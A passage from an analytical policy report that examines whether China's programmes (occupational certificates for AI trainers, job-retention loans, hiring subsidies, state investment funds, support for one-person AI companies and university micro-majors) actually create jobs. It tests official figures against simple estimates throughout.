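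The certificate probably helped Wu, although the bureau describes it only as a plus in a job application. Wu was also about to graduate from a university in a city full of technology companies. Two other students in the account, Zhang and Su, also went into data work after the programme recommended them to employers. The recommendation may have mattered more than the certificate.

Lin, a chemical engineering graduate from Yunnan province, had applied for jobs in the chemical industry and heard nothing back. After nearly a month of training in the Xuhui programme, she joined an AI data company, where she cleans and sorts chemistry data for laboratory models and earns 13,000 yuan a month. The bureau says this is 50% more than expected, which implies an expected salary of about 8,700 yuan. The bureau does not compare her pay with that of similar graduates who took no course, and the company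 hired her partly for her chemistry degree.

The programme recorded 8,935 enrolments and 5,193 certificates between October 2024 and October 2026, or 58 certificates for every 100 enrolments. It also supplied more than 1,600 workers to leading AI companies in Shanghai, or about 18 for every 100 enrolments. More than 1,000 of these workers came from central and western China.

These figures do not show how many people found work because of a certificate. The bureau does not report how many of the 1,600 held one, or how many would have found similar work anyway. But the 18% figure would understate the training's success, because many trainees were not looking for a job. They included a newspaper proofreader, a brand manager of nearly 50 and a telecoms salesman who wanted to start a business.

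Nearly all the certificates were also at the same grade. Of the 5,193 issued, 4,957 (95%) were at level 3, which China calls "senior worker". Across all occupations, the labour ministry is aiming for 40 million new certificates in 2026–2030, with 14 million (35%) at that level or higher, according to 中国政府网's *每年1000万人次！关于职业技能培训，好消息别错过* (2026). Xuhui's share may be high because many trainees were university students, who can often skip the lower levels. But the grade does not help employers choose between certificate holders when nearly all of them have the same one.

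### The September 2026 batch

On 9 September 2026 the ministry and other departments recognised these 11 occupations:

- digital twin engineering technician (a digital twin is a computer model of a real machine or place)
- embodied-intelligence robot application technician
- industrial product digital modeller
- sports data analyst
- microgrid administrator
- hydrogen fuel cell maker
- worker producing hydrogen by electrolysis
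- incense-making artisan
- shore-based ship management engineering technician
- satellite navigation equipment fitter
- corporate sustainability planner

Only the robot technician clearly involves AI, since "embodied intelligence" means AI that acts through a physical body. Digital twins and sports data may involve AI but do not depend on it. The new specialty of AI agent developer is closer to current technology than any occupation on the list.

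Official reports put more weight on the "digital" and "green" labels. Li (2026), in *Digital, green professions lead list of updated jobs*, wrote that the two groups account for nearly three-quarters of the 11 new occupations. That figure comes from adding five digital occupations to three green ones, but 中国劳动保障报's *11个新职业、23个新工种发布* (2026) notes that the microgrid administrator belongs to both groups. It was therefore counted twice, and the correct share is seven out of 11, or 64%.

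The September batch was the eighth since 2019 and brought the total to 121. According to 央视新闻, 72 of these are service occupations and 58 are labelled digital. The ministry does not publish a count of AI occupations. By 2024 it had recognised three with "artificial intelligence" in the name: the AI engineering technician, the AI trainer and the generative AI system operator, which was added that year. Including the new robot technician, about four of the 121, or 3%, are plainly AI occupations. A looser count including industrial robots, machine vision and self-driving cars would be somewhat more than a dozen.

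The full list has 113 digital occupations, 58 of them added since 2019. The other 55 must be older occupations that were later labelled digital, so growth in the number of digital occupations partly reflects reclassification.

### Does recognition create jobs?

The ministry's main argument for recognising new occupations is about training. 张 and 王 (2026), in *新华鲜报丨11个新职业发布 开辟就业新空间*, quote an official who predicts a large shortage of people with digital skills and expects the state to train more of them as it sets up new occupations. The ministry also argues that recognition gives workers a career path and helps colleges match their courses to employers' needs. In the January People's Daily commentary, Qiu Chaoyi claimed more broadly that the years of fastest technological change were also the years when China added the most new occupations.

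Recognising a new occupation can raise employment where employers have vacancies but cannot tell who is able to fill them. Suppose companies in a city have 100 openings for people to check AI output, but fill only 70 because they do not trust the applicants' claims. If a reliable certificate allows them to fill 20 more, employment rises by 20. If they could have filled all 100 anyway, the certificate only changes who gets the jobs.

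Many of the shortages in AI are of people with years of experience, which a short course cannot provide. Recognition is more likely to help with junior data work of the kind Lin found.

The ministry's own rule is the strongest evidence that recognition does not create jobs. 央视新闻 reported that a job qualifies as a new occupation only if it has good prospects and its workforce has already reached a certain size. People in China made incense for centuries before the ministry recognised incense-making artisans. The 23 new specialties include ice sculptor, fresh-flower processor and community worker, and people did all three jobs long before September.

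People were also doing AI jobs before the ministry recognised them as occupations. One of the labelling centres for relocated villagers opened in 2018, two years before the ministry recognised AI trainers. In May 2026, four months before it recognised the robot technician, 央视财经 (2026) reported that demand for people to collect robot training data was multiplying. Companies were hiring these collectors because they needed the recordings. One collector, Zhu Mianrui, guided a robot through making oatmeal about 300 times a day, and needed more than 1,000 valid recordings for that one lesson.

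This also weakens Qiu's argument. If the ministry adds occupations after new kinds of work have grown, the two will rise together even if recognition has no effect on hiring. The number of new occupations also depends on how often the ministry updates its list.

Despite this order of events, recognition might still help an occupation grow faster than it otherwise would, especially if it brings in public money. But the system is slow for a field like AI. The standard for AI engineers took two years, and Xuhui's programme produced its first AI trainer certificate in October 2024, about four years after the ministry recognised the occupation.

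Public support sometimes creates work more directly. Shanghai's Xuhui district plans to send basic image-labelling work to Yuanyang, a county in Yunnan, where local people would take a short course, label the images and send the data back. The orders from Xuhui would create those jobs, whether or not the workers had certificates.

### How much employers trust the certificates

A certificate helps only if employers trust it. Many employers trust accounting certificates, as the requirements in the job advertisements Chen and colleagues studied show. But accounting qualifications are long established, and accountants' duties vary less between employers than AI trainers' duties do.

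Some evidence casts doubt on how much the state-recognised certificate for AI trainers is worth to employers. The Xuhui programme also offers a credential from companies, because companies set the job standards and run the practical projects. Employers would have less need for this second credential if they fully trusted the official one. Wang Li, whose night-school students were preparing for the exam, called the certificate proof of learning and said that competitiveness depends on using the skills at work.

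The labour ministry also seems to see a problem with skill certificates. Its plans for 2026–2030 include a national question bank and more unified exams, so that the certificates gain authority and employers in different places accept them. This could help AI trainers more than recognising further occupations would, because local bodies now run the tests and may not be equally strict. But the ministry also wants 40 million new certificates in the same five years, and that target gives officials a reason not to make the exams too hard.

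Other organisations have their own schemes. In December 2022 the industry ministry's education and examination centre wrote a course standard for "AI data-processing engineers", whose work overlaps with that of AI trainers. In September 2025 the China Software Industry Association published criteria for "AI development engineers". An employer comparing applicants from the three schemes would have to find out what each certificate means.

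Commercial courses add to the confusion. A June 2026 advertisement, 奔赴新闻's *有机会领1000元补贴！2026「AI智能体」数字人才培训计划正式开启，20周岁以上市民均可报考* (2026), presented a course on AI agents as a way of carrying out AI Plus. The organisers limited the batch to 100 people and offered a possible 1,000-yuan subsidy. The course may be good, but an applicant could easily mistake it for part of the national certification system. The risk is greatest for people who badly need work, such as the unemployed graduates whom the trade union in the north-eastern oil city of Daqing recruited for an AI trainer course in October. That course did lead to a state-recognised certificate, according to 黑龙江日报's *大庆市人工智能训练师技能培训班开班* (2026), and the union promised to recommend jobs afterwards.

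A convincing test of the certificate would compare people who narrowly passed the exam with people who narrowly failed. The two groups would have almost the same ability, so a gap in their later employment or pay would show the effect of the certificate itself. But a gain for those who passed could come at the expense of other applicants, so researchers would also need to check whether employers had filled more posts in total.

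Wang Li raises a further difficulty for task 4. She expects AI training to become less of a separate occupation and more of a skill that people use in tourism, hotels, the media, factories and offices. If she is right, her students could benefit from the course without working as AI trainers, and the number of certificates would be a poor guide to how many jobs AI had created.

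## Can support for small firms and start-ups create jobs?

Tasks 2 and 3 are meant to help small firms and new businesses employ more people, mostly through support that already existed when the government published the guidelines. Some of this support rewards firms for keeping or hiring staff, but the official results report only the amount paid out and not the number of jobs added. The two national investment funds choose companies mainly for their technology and prospects. One-person companies, in which a single founder uses AI tools instead of employees, add one job at most unless they grow or buy services from others. More than half of the founders in one large survey were still finding out whether anybody would buy their product.

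### Loans for firms that keep their staff

Job-retention loans are special bank loans for firms that keep or add staff. In task 1, the General Office opens them to qualifying AI companies, but small firms in any industry can apply. Banks normally want property as security, which many small firms don't have. Under this scheme, they can instead look at how many people a firm employs and whether it pays their social insurance, as Tian Lihui, who heads a finance institute at Nankai University, explained in 证券日报's *金融“活水”精准滴灌 助力小微企业稳岗扩岗* (2025).

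In March 2025 the labour ministry raised the maximum loan for a small firm from 30 million to 50 million yuan. It also opened the loans to small-business owners and the self-employed, who can borrow up to 10 million. Interest is normally no more than 4% and can be as low as 2.9%. The labour minister put the scheme's outstanding loans at more than 300 billion yuan in 2024. Small firms in China owed banks 38.52 trillion yuan in mid-2026, according to 证券日报's *上半年普惠小微贷款保持增长* (2026), so the scheme probably accounts for about 1% of their borrowing.

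The lower interest rate does little for employment by itself. On a loan of 10 million yuan, the difference between 4% and 2.9% is 110,000 yuan a year, roughly the cost of one junior employee. The loans matter much more to a firm that could not otherwise borrow. A workshop with 30 staff might have plenty of orders but a customer who pays three months late. A loan that covers wages until the money arrives could save all 30 jobs, though the scheme would save none of them if another bank would have lent the same amount at 4%.

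Provinces run their own versions of the loan scheme. In Jiangsu, a firm now needs only three stable employees to qualify, and banks aim to pay out within five working days, according to 扬子晚报's *省人社厅发布2026版“苏岗贷”金融产品与就业服务清单，助力中小微企业稳岗扩岗* (2026). Firms with a good record of keeping staff can get a lower interest rate. Jiangsu has also extended the scheme to one-person companies, even though banks base the loans on a firm's workforce. The province presumably hopes that some of these companies will hire later. It also plans to track the loans' effect on employment, which could eventually produce better evidence than the loan balance.

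Officials often mention two other payments alongside the loans, both from unemployment insurance. The first is a refund of contributions to firms that laid off few or no staff in the previous year. Small and medium-sized firms can recover up to 60% of what they paid and large ones up to 30%, as 第一财经 reported from a ministry briefing in July 2026. The conditions are loose for the smallest firms, so one with 30 insured employees can lay off six and still qualify.

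The second is a subsidy of up to 1,500 yuan for each recent graduate or registered unemployed person aged 16 to 24 whom a firm hires. The firm has to sign a contract and pay at least three months of social insurance. At a salary of 5,000 yuan a month, the subsidy is worth 2.5% of the first year's pay. A firm seems unlikely to create a post for that amount, though the subsidy could persuade it to choose a graduate over an older applicant for a post that already exists.

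Some cheap credit for small firms does not favour hiring. The central government pays 1.5 percentage points of the interest on loans made from January 2026 to small private firms buying fixed assets, under the finance ministry's *关于实施中小微企业贷款贴息政策的通知* (2026). AI is among the eligible fields. The subsidy lasts up to two years and covers loans of up to 50 million yuan, so a firm that borrows the maximum saves 750,000 yuan a year. The machines it buys could need more operators or replace them. Jiang Xiaojuan has complained that tax relief also favours equipment over staff.

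### Cheaper AI for small firms

Task 2 also aims to make AI affordable for small firms. The General Office wants suppliers to develop "small, fast, light and accurate" (小快轻准) digital products, meaning software that a firm can install quickly and cheaply without an IT department. The industry ministry had already issued guidelines for such products on 27 July. According to Zhitong Finance's *Promoting the deep integration and application of artificial intelligence* (2026), the ministry encouraged suppliers to move from software that follows rules or assists with decisions to software that makes decisions itself.

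In April, the ministry launched a programme to make computing cheaper. Its best-known ideas are "computing power banks" and "computing power supermarkets" (The Manila Times, *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation*, 2026). In a computing power bank, a firm deposits unused capacity and draws on capacity elsewhere when it needs some. Guo Liang, an engineer at a government research institute, says such services replace a large one-off purchase with something closer to a subscription (祝, *AI中小企业创业支持计划发布，新培育科创型中小企业1万家以上*, 2026).

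Officials must also guarantee that small firms and self-employed people can lawfully use data and algorithms on equal terms. The General Office doesn't specify which data or who should supply them. The industry ministry, by contrast, has said that start-ups should gradually get access to high-quality datasets in smart manufacturing, materials research and biomedicine. These could help a company that designs drugs with AI, but a noodle shop would benefit more from the customer records held by its food-delivery app, and the ministry doesn't list any data of that kind.

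The General Office expects cheaper AI to let small firms employ more people. Bookkeeping is a good test because nearly every firm needs it. Yao Zhenguo, a data analyst in Shanghai with ten years in finance, started a business in 2025 that uses AI agents to keep accounts and file taxes for more than 100 small and medium-sized firms. The work takes 15 minutes, compared with five hours for a traditional finance team, according to Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026).

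If each of 100 clients needs this once a month, and the five hours are one person's time, the monthly work falls from 500 hours to 25. At 170 hours a month per employee, the 475 hours saved equal nearly three full-time jobs. Clients who used to pay a bookkeeper no longer need one. Clients who did the books themselves lose no employee and gain several hours a month to find customers, which could eventually lead them to hire. The effect on jobs depends on how many clients are of each kind.

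### The start-up plan and the four models

The support programme for small AI businesses in task 2 also predates the guidelines. The industry ministry published it seven weeks earlier, on 4 September 2026, and it runs until 2028. Its targets include at least 10,000 new technology-based and innovative small firms, more than 2,000 "little giants", ten incubators, ten public service platforms and ten industrial clusters.

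Ten thousand firms with 20 employees each would provide 200,000 jobs over three years, equal to 1.6% of the 2026 graduating class. Even that may overstate the plan's effect. The ministry will "cultivate" (培育) these firms, so an existing company that gains official recognition as an innovative small firm could count towards the target without hiring anybody.

The plan's most promising measures aim to help start-ups find customers. The ministry wants large companies to let start-ups test products in their factories and offices, and then to buy the products that work. Local governments can also appoint "scenario partners", such as large manufacturers and trade associations, to collect problems that AI might solve and arrange trials, according to 证券时报's *利好来了，工信部发文* (2026). 第一财经 reported that a start-up short of cash may be able to pay for computing or data with its own shares.

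Task 3 adds four models that pair entrepreneurship with something else. The General Office names them without defining them, but the start-up plan and some real businesses suggest what it means:

- **Research results:** A university team starts a company to sell its own invention. The start-up plan supports this, and also wants professional "technology managers" to look for research with commercial potential.
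- **Industry:** A founder supplies an established industry, for example with software that checks parts for a local car maker.
- **Vocational skills:** A founder sells an existing skill in a new way, as Yao does with accounting.
- **Everyday needs:** A founder serves households, perhaps by using AI to match elderly people with carers.

The last model has the best prospects for creating jobs, for the reason Cai Fang gave about services. A business that arranges home care needs carers as well as software, whereas a business like Yao's makes money because it needs so little labour.

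For all four, officials are to carry out existing start-up policies and provide incubation. An incubator typically offers a new company space, advice and introductions to investors. One way to get support is through the labour ministry's 2026 start-up contest. A ministry official told Xinhua in April that the contest offers funding, a place in a business park and training to entrants whose projects go ahead.

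Both tasks rely on open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. A founder who builds on a free model avoids the huge cost of training one. The industry ministry wants AtomGit, the national open-source community for AI, to give start-ups more high-quality models, tools and datasets, according to 中国基金报's *事关人工智能创业企业！工信部发文了* (2026). The ministry encourages start-ups to contribute their own in return. It also wants to help leading contributors to open-source projects, who may be unpaid, earn a living from their work.

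Free software makes products cheaper to build, but many founders have trouble selling what they build. A product manager in Hangzhou used AI to make four products in quick succession, found no users for any of them, and at one point had 986 yuan left, according to 定焦One's *跟风“一人公司”：忙了半年，0收入* (2026). Open-source tools would have saved the product manager some time and money but would not have brought in customers. Established companies can also use these free tools to automate existing jobs.

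### How the two national funds invest

In task 3, the General Office wants two government investment funds to support AI companies on market terms. Governments start these funds with public money to buy stakes in companies, usually alongside private investors.

The larger fund is the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that the central government has put in 100 billion yuan and that local governments, state-owned enterprises, financial institutions and private investors can contribute at lower levels. In Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026), a science ministry official estimated that the fund would eventually total 1 trillion yuan. The government established the fund on 21 July 2025 and launched it on 26 December, according to 智通財經 (2025).

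The National AI Industry Investment Fund was set up in January 2025 and has 60.06 billion yuan. 环球网 reported that the fund's two contributors are Guozhitou, a Shanghai fund manager, and the third phase of China's national chip fund. McKay reports in *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy* that an industry ministry official said the fund focuses on early-stage AI projects.

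| | Venture Capital Guidance Fund | AI Industry Investment Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025, launched in December | January 2025 |
| Size | 100 billion yuan of central money; about 1 trillion expected in all | 60.06 billion yuan |
| Fields | Chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, aerospace and others | AI, including chips and robots |
| Route to companies | Mostly through regional funds and sub-funds | Direct stakes |
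| Early investments | Agreements in principle with 49 sub-funds and 27 projects | Stakes in a chip designer and a robot maker |

Money from the guidance fund usually passes through three layers before it reaches a company. The national fund invests in three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The regional funds invest in smaller sub-funds, whose managers choose the companies. A regional fund cannot be the largest investor in a sub-fund, so each sub-fund must also raise money from other investors. Sub-funds must put at least 70% of their capital into companies at the earliest stages.

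China Daily published two figures for the size of the three regional funds. Ouyang reported that they were expected to exceed 50 billion yuan in total, while China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) gave more than 50 billion yuan each. The second figure is more plausible, since under the first the three funds together would be half the size of the national fund that finances them.

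By a rough estimate, the fund could pay for about 400,000 jobs for five years, fewer than one for every 1,000 urban workers. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds with an average size of no more than 1 billion yuan, or about 600 billion in all. The fund looks for companies worth up to 500 million yuan and invests no more than 50 million in each deal, according to The Edge Singapore. At that maximum, 600 billion yuan would pay for 12,000 deals. If each company spent the whole 50 million on engineers who cost 300,000 yuan a year each, it could employ 33 of them for five years.

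Companies also have to buy equipment and computing, so the investment would pay for fewer people than that. Successful companies could later hire many more out of their own revenue. But only some of these companies will work on AI, and some would have found private investors without the fund, in which case public money replaces private money and adds no jobs. The government warns against crowding out private capital, and against several funds investing in the same industries, in its trial rules for such funds, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法*.

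The same rules list the funds' purposes, which include technological innovation, new industries and the upgrading of old ones, but not employment. This makes task 3 harder to carry out. A fund manager who invests on market terms wants a high return, and the highest may come from a company that expects to serve a million customers with 15 people and a lot of software.

The AI fund's early investments fit that pattern. It took a stake in a chip-design company founded in December 2023, according to GMT8 Press' *National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invests in chip research and development* (2026). The company's registered capital rose by only about 2.6% at the time, so if the fund bought only new shares, it holds a small minority stake. The investment database Fundable also lists Deep Robotics, a robot maker, among the fund's holdings. Both companies could become important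 to Chinese industry, but chip design and robotics are not obvious sources of work for displaced clerks.

### How many one-person companies there are

*China Bets on AI 'One-Person Companies' to Boost Employment* (Zhou and Fan, Caixin) defines a one-person company as a business whose single founder uses AI tools to run everything from product development to customer service, and contrasts it with ordinary self-employment. In an extreme example, Zhang Qianchao in Hangzhou sells baseball caps abroad with the help of 80 AI agents, which follow fashions on social media, design new caps and answer customers. Zhang had no experience of cross-border trade and set up the operation in two months.

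News reports often say that China has more than 16 million one-person companies. That was the number of one-person limited liability companies in June 2025, according to the Hangzhou government's *AI-powered one-person companies emerge as new business model in China* (2026). Legally, the term means a company with one shareholder, who may employ any number of people. China Daily put these companies at 27.4% of all enterprises in China, and they must include many ordinary shops, workshops and trading firms that have nothing to do with AI.

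New registrations rose sharply months before AI agents became popular in China in early 2026, so the rise may not be the AI boom it resembles. They reached 2.86 million in the first half of 2025, up 47% from a year earlier, according to The Star's *'One-person companies' taking economy by storm* (2026). Company registers are unlikely to show whether AI is behind the growth, because founders who rely on AI register in the same way as anyone else, as People's Daily's *China sees surge in one-person companies in AI era* (2026) explains.

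The "communities" where these founders work are easier to count. They are usually shared offices with some services attached. According to Xinhua, there were about 90 in March 2026 and more than 800, in 94 cities, by the end of August. China Services Info's *Leaner, keener* reported that a hub in Hangzhou had just over 20 companies in March, and that one in Shanghai's Lujiazui financial district filled up with more than 30 in its first week. If 20 to 30 companies is typical, the 800 communities house between 16,000 and 24,000. Many other founders work from home, but the true number of AI-run companies is probably much closer to this estimate than to 16 million.

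Some tenants were already in business when they moved in. Nan Chuan, one of the first founders to join the Lujiazui community, had started the company in 2023. Wu Zhen joined the Hangzhou hub in January 2026 with a virtual performance platform dating from the pandemic. Both companies add to the number of tenants, but the two sites did not create either person's job.

### What cities offer founders

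Local governments began to compete for founders of one-person companies in late 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Beijing's Haidian district published the capital's first service plan for them on 8 December and that Shenzhen's Bao'an district opened a community in February. Shanghai's new five-year plan names one-person companies as a form of AI-enabled entrepreneurship, according to the Jiading district government's *AI-powered one-person companies take off in Jiading* (2026).

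The offers usually combine cheap space and computing. *China's One-Person Economy* (王, 2026) reported that Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, gives founders three years of free rent and low-cost computing. Guangdong province offers a one-off grant, a rent subsidy and a further payment to founders who employ other people. 祝 also described a scheme in Hubei province, which has set aside an initial 20 million yuan for free computing, up to 3,000 yuan per company. That is enough for about 6,700 companies at the full amount.

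A 2026 industry report found that computing was the largest fixed cost for solo founders, and that one in five spent more than 200 dollars a month on it. At 200 dollars a month, Hubei's 3,000 yuan subsidy would run out in a little over two months.

Shenzhen aims to develop more than 1,000 fast-growing AI start-ups and attract over 10,000 people who work in AI innovation and entrepreneurship. It also pays graduates up to 100,000 yuan if they move their household registration to the city, according to Shenzhen Government Online. A founder who moves there for the money adds no jobs to China as a whole, just as a factory that moves inland adds none, and free rent can have the same effect. With nearly 100 cities making such offers, much of the spending may go on attracting founders who would have started a business anyway.

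Founders may need customers more than workspace. Gao Ming started a company in Chongqing after 16 years at a large internet company and found that occasional orders from friends and former colleagues weren't enough. The local community brought in four big companies, divided their projects into smaller assignments and matched these with its members. Gao won four assignments, worth about 300,000 yuan. Wang Nuo, an investor whose platform has supported ten one-person start-ups, also told Caixin that orders and commercial opportunities matter most at this stage.

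Other rules hinder one-person companies. One founder needed a licence to provide commercial internet services, but the local regulator wanted proof that the company had paid at least a month's social insurance for three responsible staff. The founder had designed the business for one person and had to hire two more before applying. Those two people would count as newly employed, although the founder didn't need them.

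### What founders earn and how many give up

In the largest survey, conducted by a community in Hangzhou and published in April 2026, 52.4% of more than 1,500 entrepreneurs were still testing whether there was a market for their product. The boom was only a few months old at the time, so the figure partly reflects how new many of the businesses were. Xinhua did not report what the respondents earned.

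定焦One interviewed five founders in June and found that most were struggling. A 31-year-old software architect in Chengdu had left a large technology company in January. The architect worked nine or ten hours a day, six days a week, and had two products online but no users or income. A programmer in Shenzhen tried twice to start a business, then went back to a salaried job. The first attempt depended on a 100,000-yuan consulting contract that fell through, and the second on AI-made dramas whose producers argued or paid late.

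The fifth founder, a former corporate trainer, was doing better, making about 20,000 yuan a month, slightly less than before. The founder had met 50 to 60 other people running AI businesses alone. About 20% of them could live on what they earned, and fewer than 10% earned as much as they had as employees. Seven or eight (12% to 16%) were preparing to return to employment.

These are one person's impressions, and founders who seek a trainer's advice may be doing worse than average. The impressions are still more informative than the success stories in official reports, which feature founders the communities are proud of. Gao's company, for example, took in more than 600,000 yuan in its first few months, but Gao has to pay for computing, tax and insurance out of that revenue.

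The number of closures is even less certain. A founder with no customers can keep a company registered at little cost while looking for work, so even a count of formal closures would miss many failures. If the founder still works at the business every day, the unemployment survey would probably count them as employed. Zhu Tian made a similar point about people who lose a regular job and turn to ride-hailing.

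Success also seems to depend on experience that young people don't have. Liao Zerui, an early investor in one-person companies, gives priority to founders who know their industry well. Yao had spent ten years in finance and Gao 16 in technology. Yet IANS's *Unemployed Chinese youth launching solo AI startups in a brutal market* (2026) reports that more unemployed young people are now starting AI businesses alone. Nie Riming, of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, told Huang that about 70% of China's unemployed young people are university graduates. They can use AI tools at least as well as Yao, but few of them know which accounting tasks small firms would pay someone else to do.

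### Can a company without staff create jobs?

Wang (2026) reported in *One-person companies find home in Yangtze River Delta* that officials and local experts often describe one-person companies as a source of employment. But such a company employs only its founder, and AI agents may be the reason it hires no one else. Zhang Qianchao intended to recruit a team to sell the caps but changed plans once agents became widely available.

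One reply is that founders support jobs at the businesses they buy from. Factories make Zhang's caps and couriers deliver them, and many of the customers are in Europe and the United States. Zhang's business brings new work to China if those customers would otherwise have bought caps made outside China, but it mostly moves work between factories if they would have bought from another Chinese exporter. A founder who sells only software creates less work this way, because the main purchase is computing, which supports few jobs per yuan spent.

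Another reply is that a few of these companies will grow. Suppose that out of 100 founders, 80 give up, 18 carry on alone and two build companies with 20 people each. Of the resulting 58 jobs, 40 are in those two companies. A community that helps all 100 founders equally spends most of its money on businesses that will never hire, but it may have little choice, since nobody can reliably tell at the start which two will grow. Xinhua expects most one-person companies to stay small and specialised. It expects growth from a minority that have their own technology, steady customers or access to unusual markets.

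The effect on employment also depends on whether founders already had jobs. An unemployed person who starts a business and lives off it adds one to the number of people earning a living. The architect in Chengdu left a job to start a business with no income. If the old employer filled the post, somebody else gained work, but if it gave the tasks to an AI agent, the number of people earning a living fell by one.

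Gao's orders show how jobs can move between firms without anybody intending it. Large companies in China increasingly hand work outside their main business to specialists. When one of them pays Gao to make videos with AI presenters, it may be buying something it would never have made itself, or it may be replacing an employee or a design agency. If it is replacing one of these, the work goes from somebody with a salary and an employer who pays social insurance to somebody who has to find their own income and pay for their own insurance. The product manager in Hangzhou had to use savings to keep up insurance contributions after leaving a job.

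In Task 15, which concerns income distribution, the General Office gives this kind of work some official backing by saying it wants to develop "innovative forms of work such as intelligent agents" (智能代理等创新型工作形态). The phrase is puzzling because an agent is software, not a job. It most likely refers to people who work through agents, as Zhang does, and perhaps to those who build them, since the September start-up plan also supports agent developers. The stated purpose is to help workers extend their abilities and share in the benefits of new technology.

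AI agents could raise a founder's income considerably, because a person who does the work of a team can keep much of what the team would have earned. But the team members then earn nothing from that work, so task 15 could make incomes more unequal, even though the General Office placed the phrase in a task about sharing the gains.

### Jobs added and jobs moved

To find out how many jobs any of these measures adds, it is necessary to subtract two groups from the jobs it supports. Some would have existed without the support. Others exist only because a supported firm took business or workers from a competitor. If *G* is the number of supported jobs, *a* the share that would have existed anyway and *m* the share of the remainder that came from other firms, the number of extra jobs is

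*G* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*)

The hiring subsidy for young people shows how much this matters. The government paid out 900 million yuan in the first half of 2026, at no more than 1,500 yuan per hire, so the subsidy covered at least 600,000 hires. The table assumes exactly 600,000 hires and that half of the additional ones came at the expense of other firms. It varies only the share of hires that would have happened anyway.

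| Hires that would have happened anyway | Extra jobs | Cost of each extra job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150,000 | 6,000 yuan |
| 70% | 90,000 | 10,000 yuan |
| 95% | 15,000 | 60,000 yuan |

The subsidy is good value in the first two cases, though a job that lasts only three months is worth much less than a permanent one. In the last case, it costs about as much as a year's salary at 5,000 yuan a month. The official totals are the same in all three cases, so it is impossible to tell from them which is most accurate.

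The same problem affects the loan balance, the number of communities and the 10,000 new firms in the start-up plan. Each figure measures the amount of support or the number of recipients, without a comparison group of similar firms that got no help. Banks and fund managers also choose firms that look healthy, and healthy firms tend to hire more even without support.

Some of the programmes' eligibility limits would allow a fairer comparison. When Jiangsu lowered its requirement to three employees, firms that had been slightly too small became eligible for the loans. Researchers could compare their later hiring with that of similar firms in a province that kept a higher minimum. They could also compare companies valued just under the guidance fund's limit of 500 million yuan with those just over it, but would need to check whether any companies had held their valuation down to qualify.

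As with the company-level studies of AI, researchers making these comparisons could mistake jobs that moved from elsewhere for new ones, so they would also have to measure employment across the whole industry or city.

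## Do the education and training programmes lead to jobs?

The General Office intends tasks 8 and 9 to give people the skills for jobs in AI. China provided more than 11 million subsidised training places in 2025, and its universities had opened nearly 10,000 micro-majors by May 2026. But officials mostly count places and certificates. When they do report how many trainees have jobs, they don't compare them with similar people who took no course. In trials abroad, ordinary vocational training raised employment by only a few percentage points on average. Some longer programmes built around employers' needs did much better, though they chose their trainees carefully.

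### Degrees and the wait for graduates

In task 8, as 第一财经 printed it, the General Office encourages universities and vocational colleges to change their degree programmes faster and to open urgently needed AI programmes outside the normal pattern (超常规). It also wants more degrees that combine AI with another discipline. Leading technology companies are to help write courses, train teachers and improve equipment.

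Universities had been adding AI programmes long before the guidelines. *Universities cater to AI study demand* (Zou, 2026) reports that more than 600 universities offered an undergraduate AI programme in 2026, compared with 35 that had approval in 2018. An education ministry official said there were nearly 2,000 master's and doctoral programmes in intelligence science and technology, with more than 600,000 students and almost 100,000 graduates a year (陈, 2026, *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*). Some of the growth is reorganisation. The research company MyCOS told Zou that universities often form an AI school by merging their existing computer science, big data and automation programmes.

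From 2021 to 2025 universities closed or suspended more undergraduate programmes (12,200) than they added (10,200), according to 欧 (2026), in *教育部发布2026年本科专业目录*. In 2026 the share of programmes that changed passed 10% for the first time.

The ministry's 2026 catalogue has 883 majors, 38 of them new. Many combine AI with an older subject. The University of Science and Technology of China will teach "business AI", which covers the use of AI agents in management, and East China Normal University will teach computational linguistics (张, 2026, *今年新增本科专业都有哪些新动向*). Nine universities will offer embodied intelligence.

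Vocational colleges can also choose from 27 new programmes, according to 微言教育's *《职业教育专业目录》增补27个新专业，教育部解读来了* (2026). The education ministry matched some to new occupations, such as a humanoid robot engineering programme for robot technicians. Others prepare students to care for infants or run holidays for elderly people, work that AI is less likely to take over.

Zhang Duanhong of Tongji University said in Xinhua's *As AI reshapes jobs, China's universities race to patch up traditional majors* (2026) that a new major usually takes four to five years from planning to its first graduates. If a university started planning one when the government published the guidelines in October 2026, its first graduates would probably look for work in the summer of 2031. Even students in the 38 majors already in the catalogue cannot finish a four-year degree before 2030.

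The delay matters because employers' needs can change before students graduate. Students on the first 35 AI degree programmes, approved in 2018, could finish a four-year course in 2022 at the earliest, the year ChatGPT came out. Their universities had designed the courses before anybody knew how employers would use language models. Hou Dibo, who runs the embodied intelligence major at Zhejiang University, expects demand for such graduates to grow exponentially over the next few years, but the first of them will not enter the job market until 2030.

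Jin Li, the president of Fudan University, thinks universities should stop trying to turn out "finished products", because AI models change every few months. He wants graduates who can quickly find their way in an unfamiliar field. Fang Fuquan, the president of Capital Normal University, warned against neglecting mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities in the rush to teach AI applications. Their advice makes sense for a degree, since a student who understands statistics can learn next year's tools, but it is less useful to somebody who needs a job in three months.

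### Micro-majors

Micro-majors are the government's quickest way to change what students learn. A student takes three to eight courses in one subject alongside a full degree, often in the evening or at weekends. The university can use its existing teachers and courses and does not need to create a new degree.

In March 2025 the education ministry planned 1,000 micro-majors and 1,000 vocational training courses (Xinhua, *Bridging skills gap, China equips college grads for evolving job market*, 2025). Fourteen months later, 1,433 universities had nearly 10,000 micro-majors with about 300,000 students, or around 30 students per micro-major. Not all of these concern AI, since the plan covers 12 fields, including drones and other low-altitude flying.

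So far, few students take micro-majors, only about 0.6% of the class of 2025. Universities set up 2,654 micro-majors for that class, and 74,000 graduates took one, according to 耳东 (2026), *四年专业不够用，高校开始给毕业生“打补丁”*.

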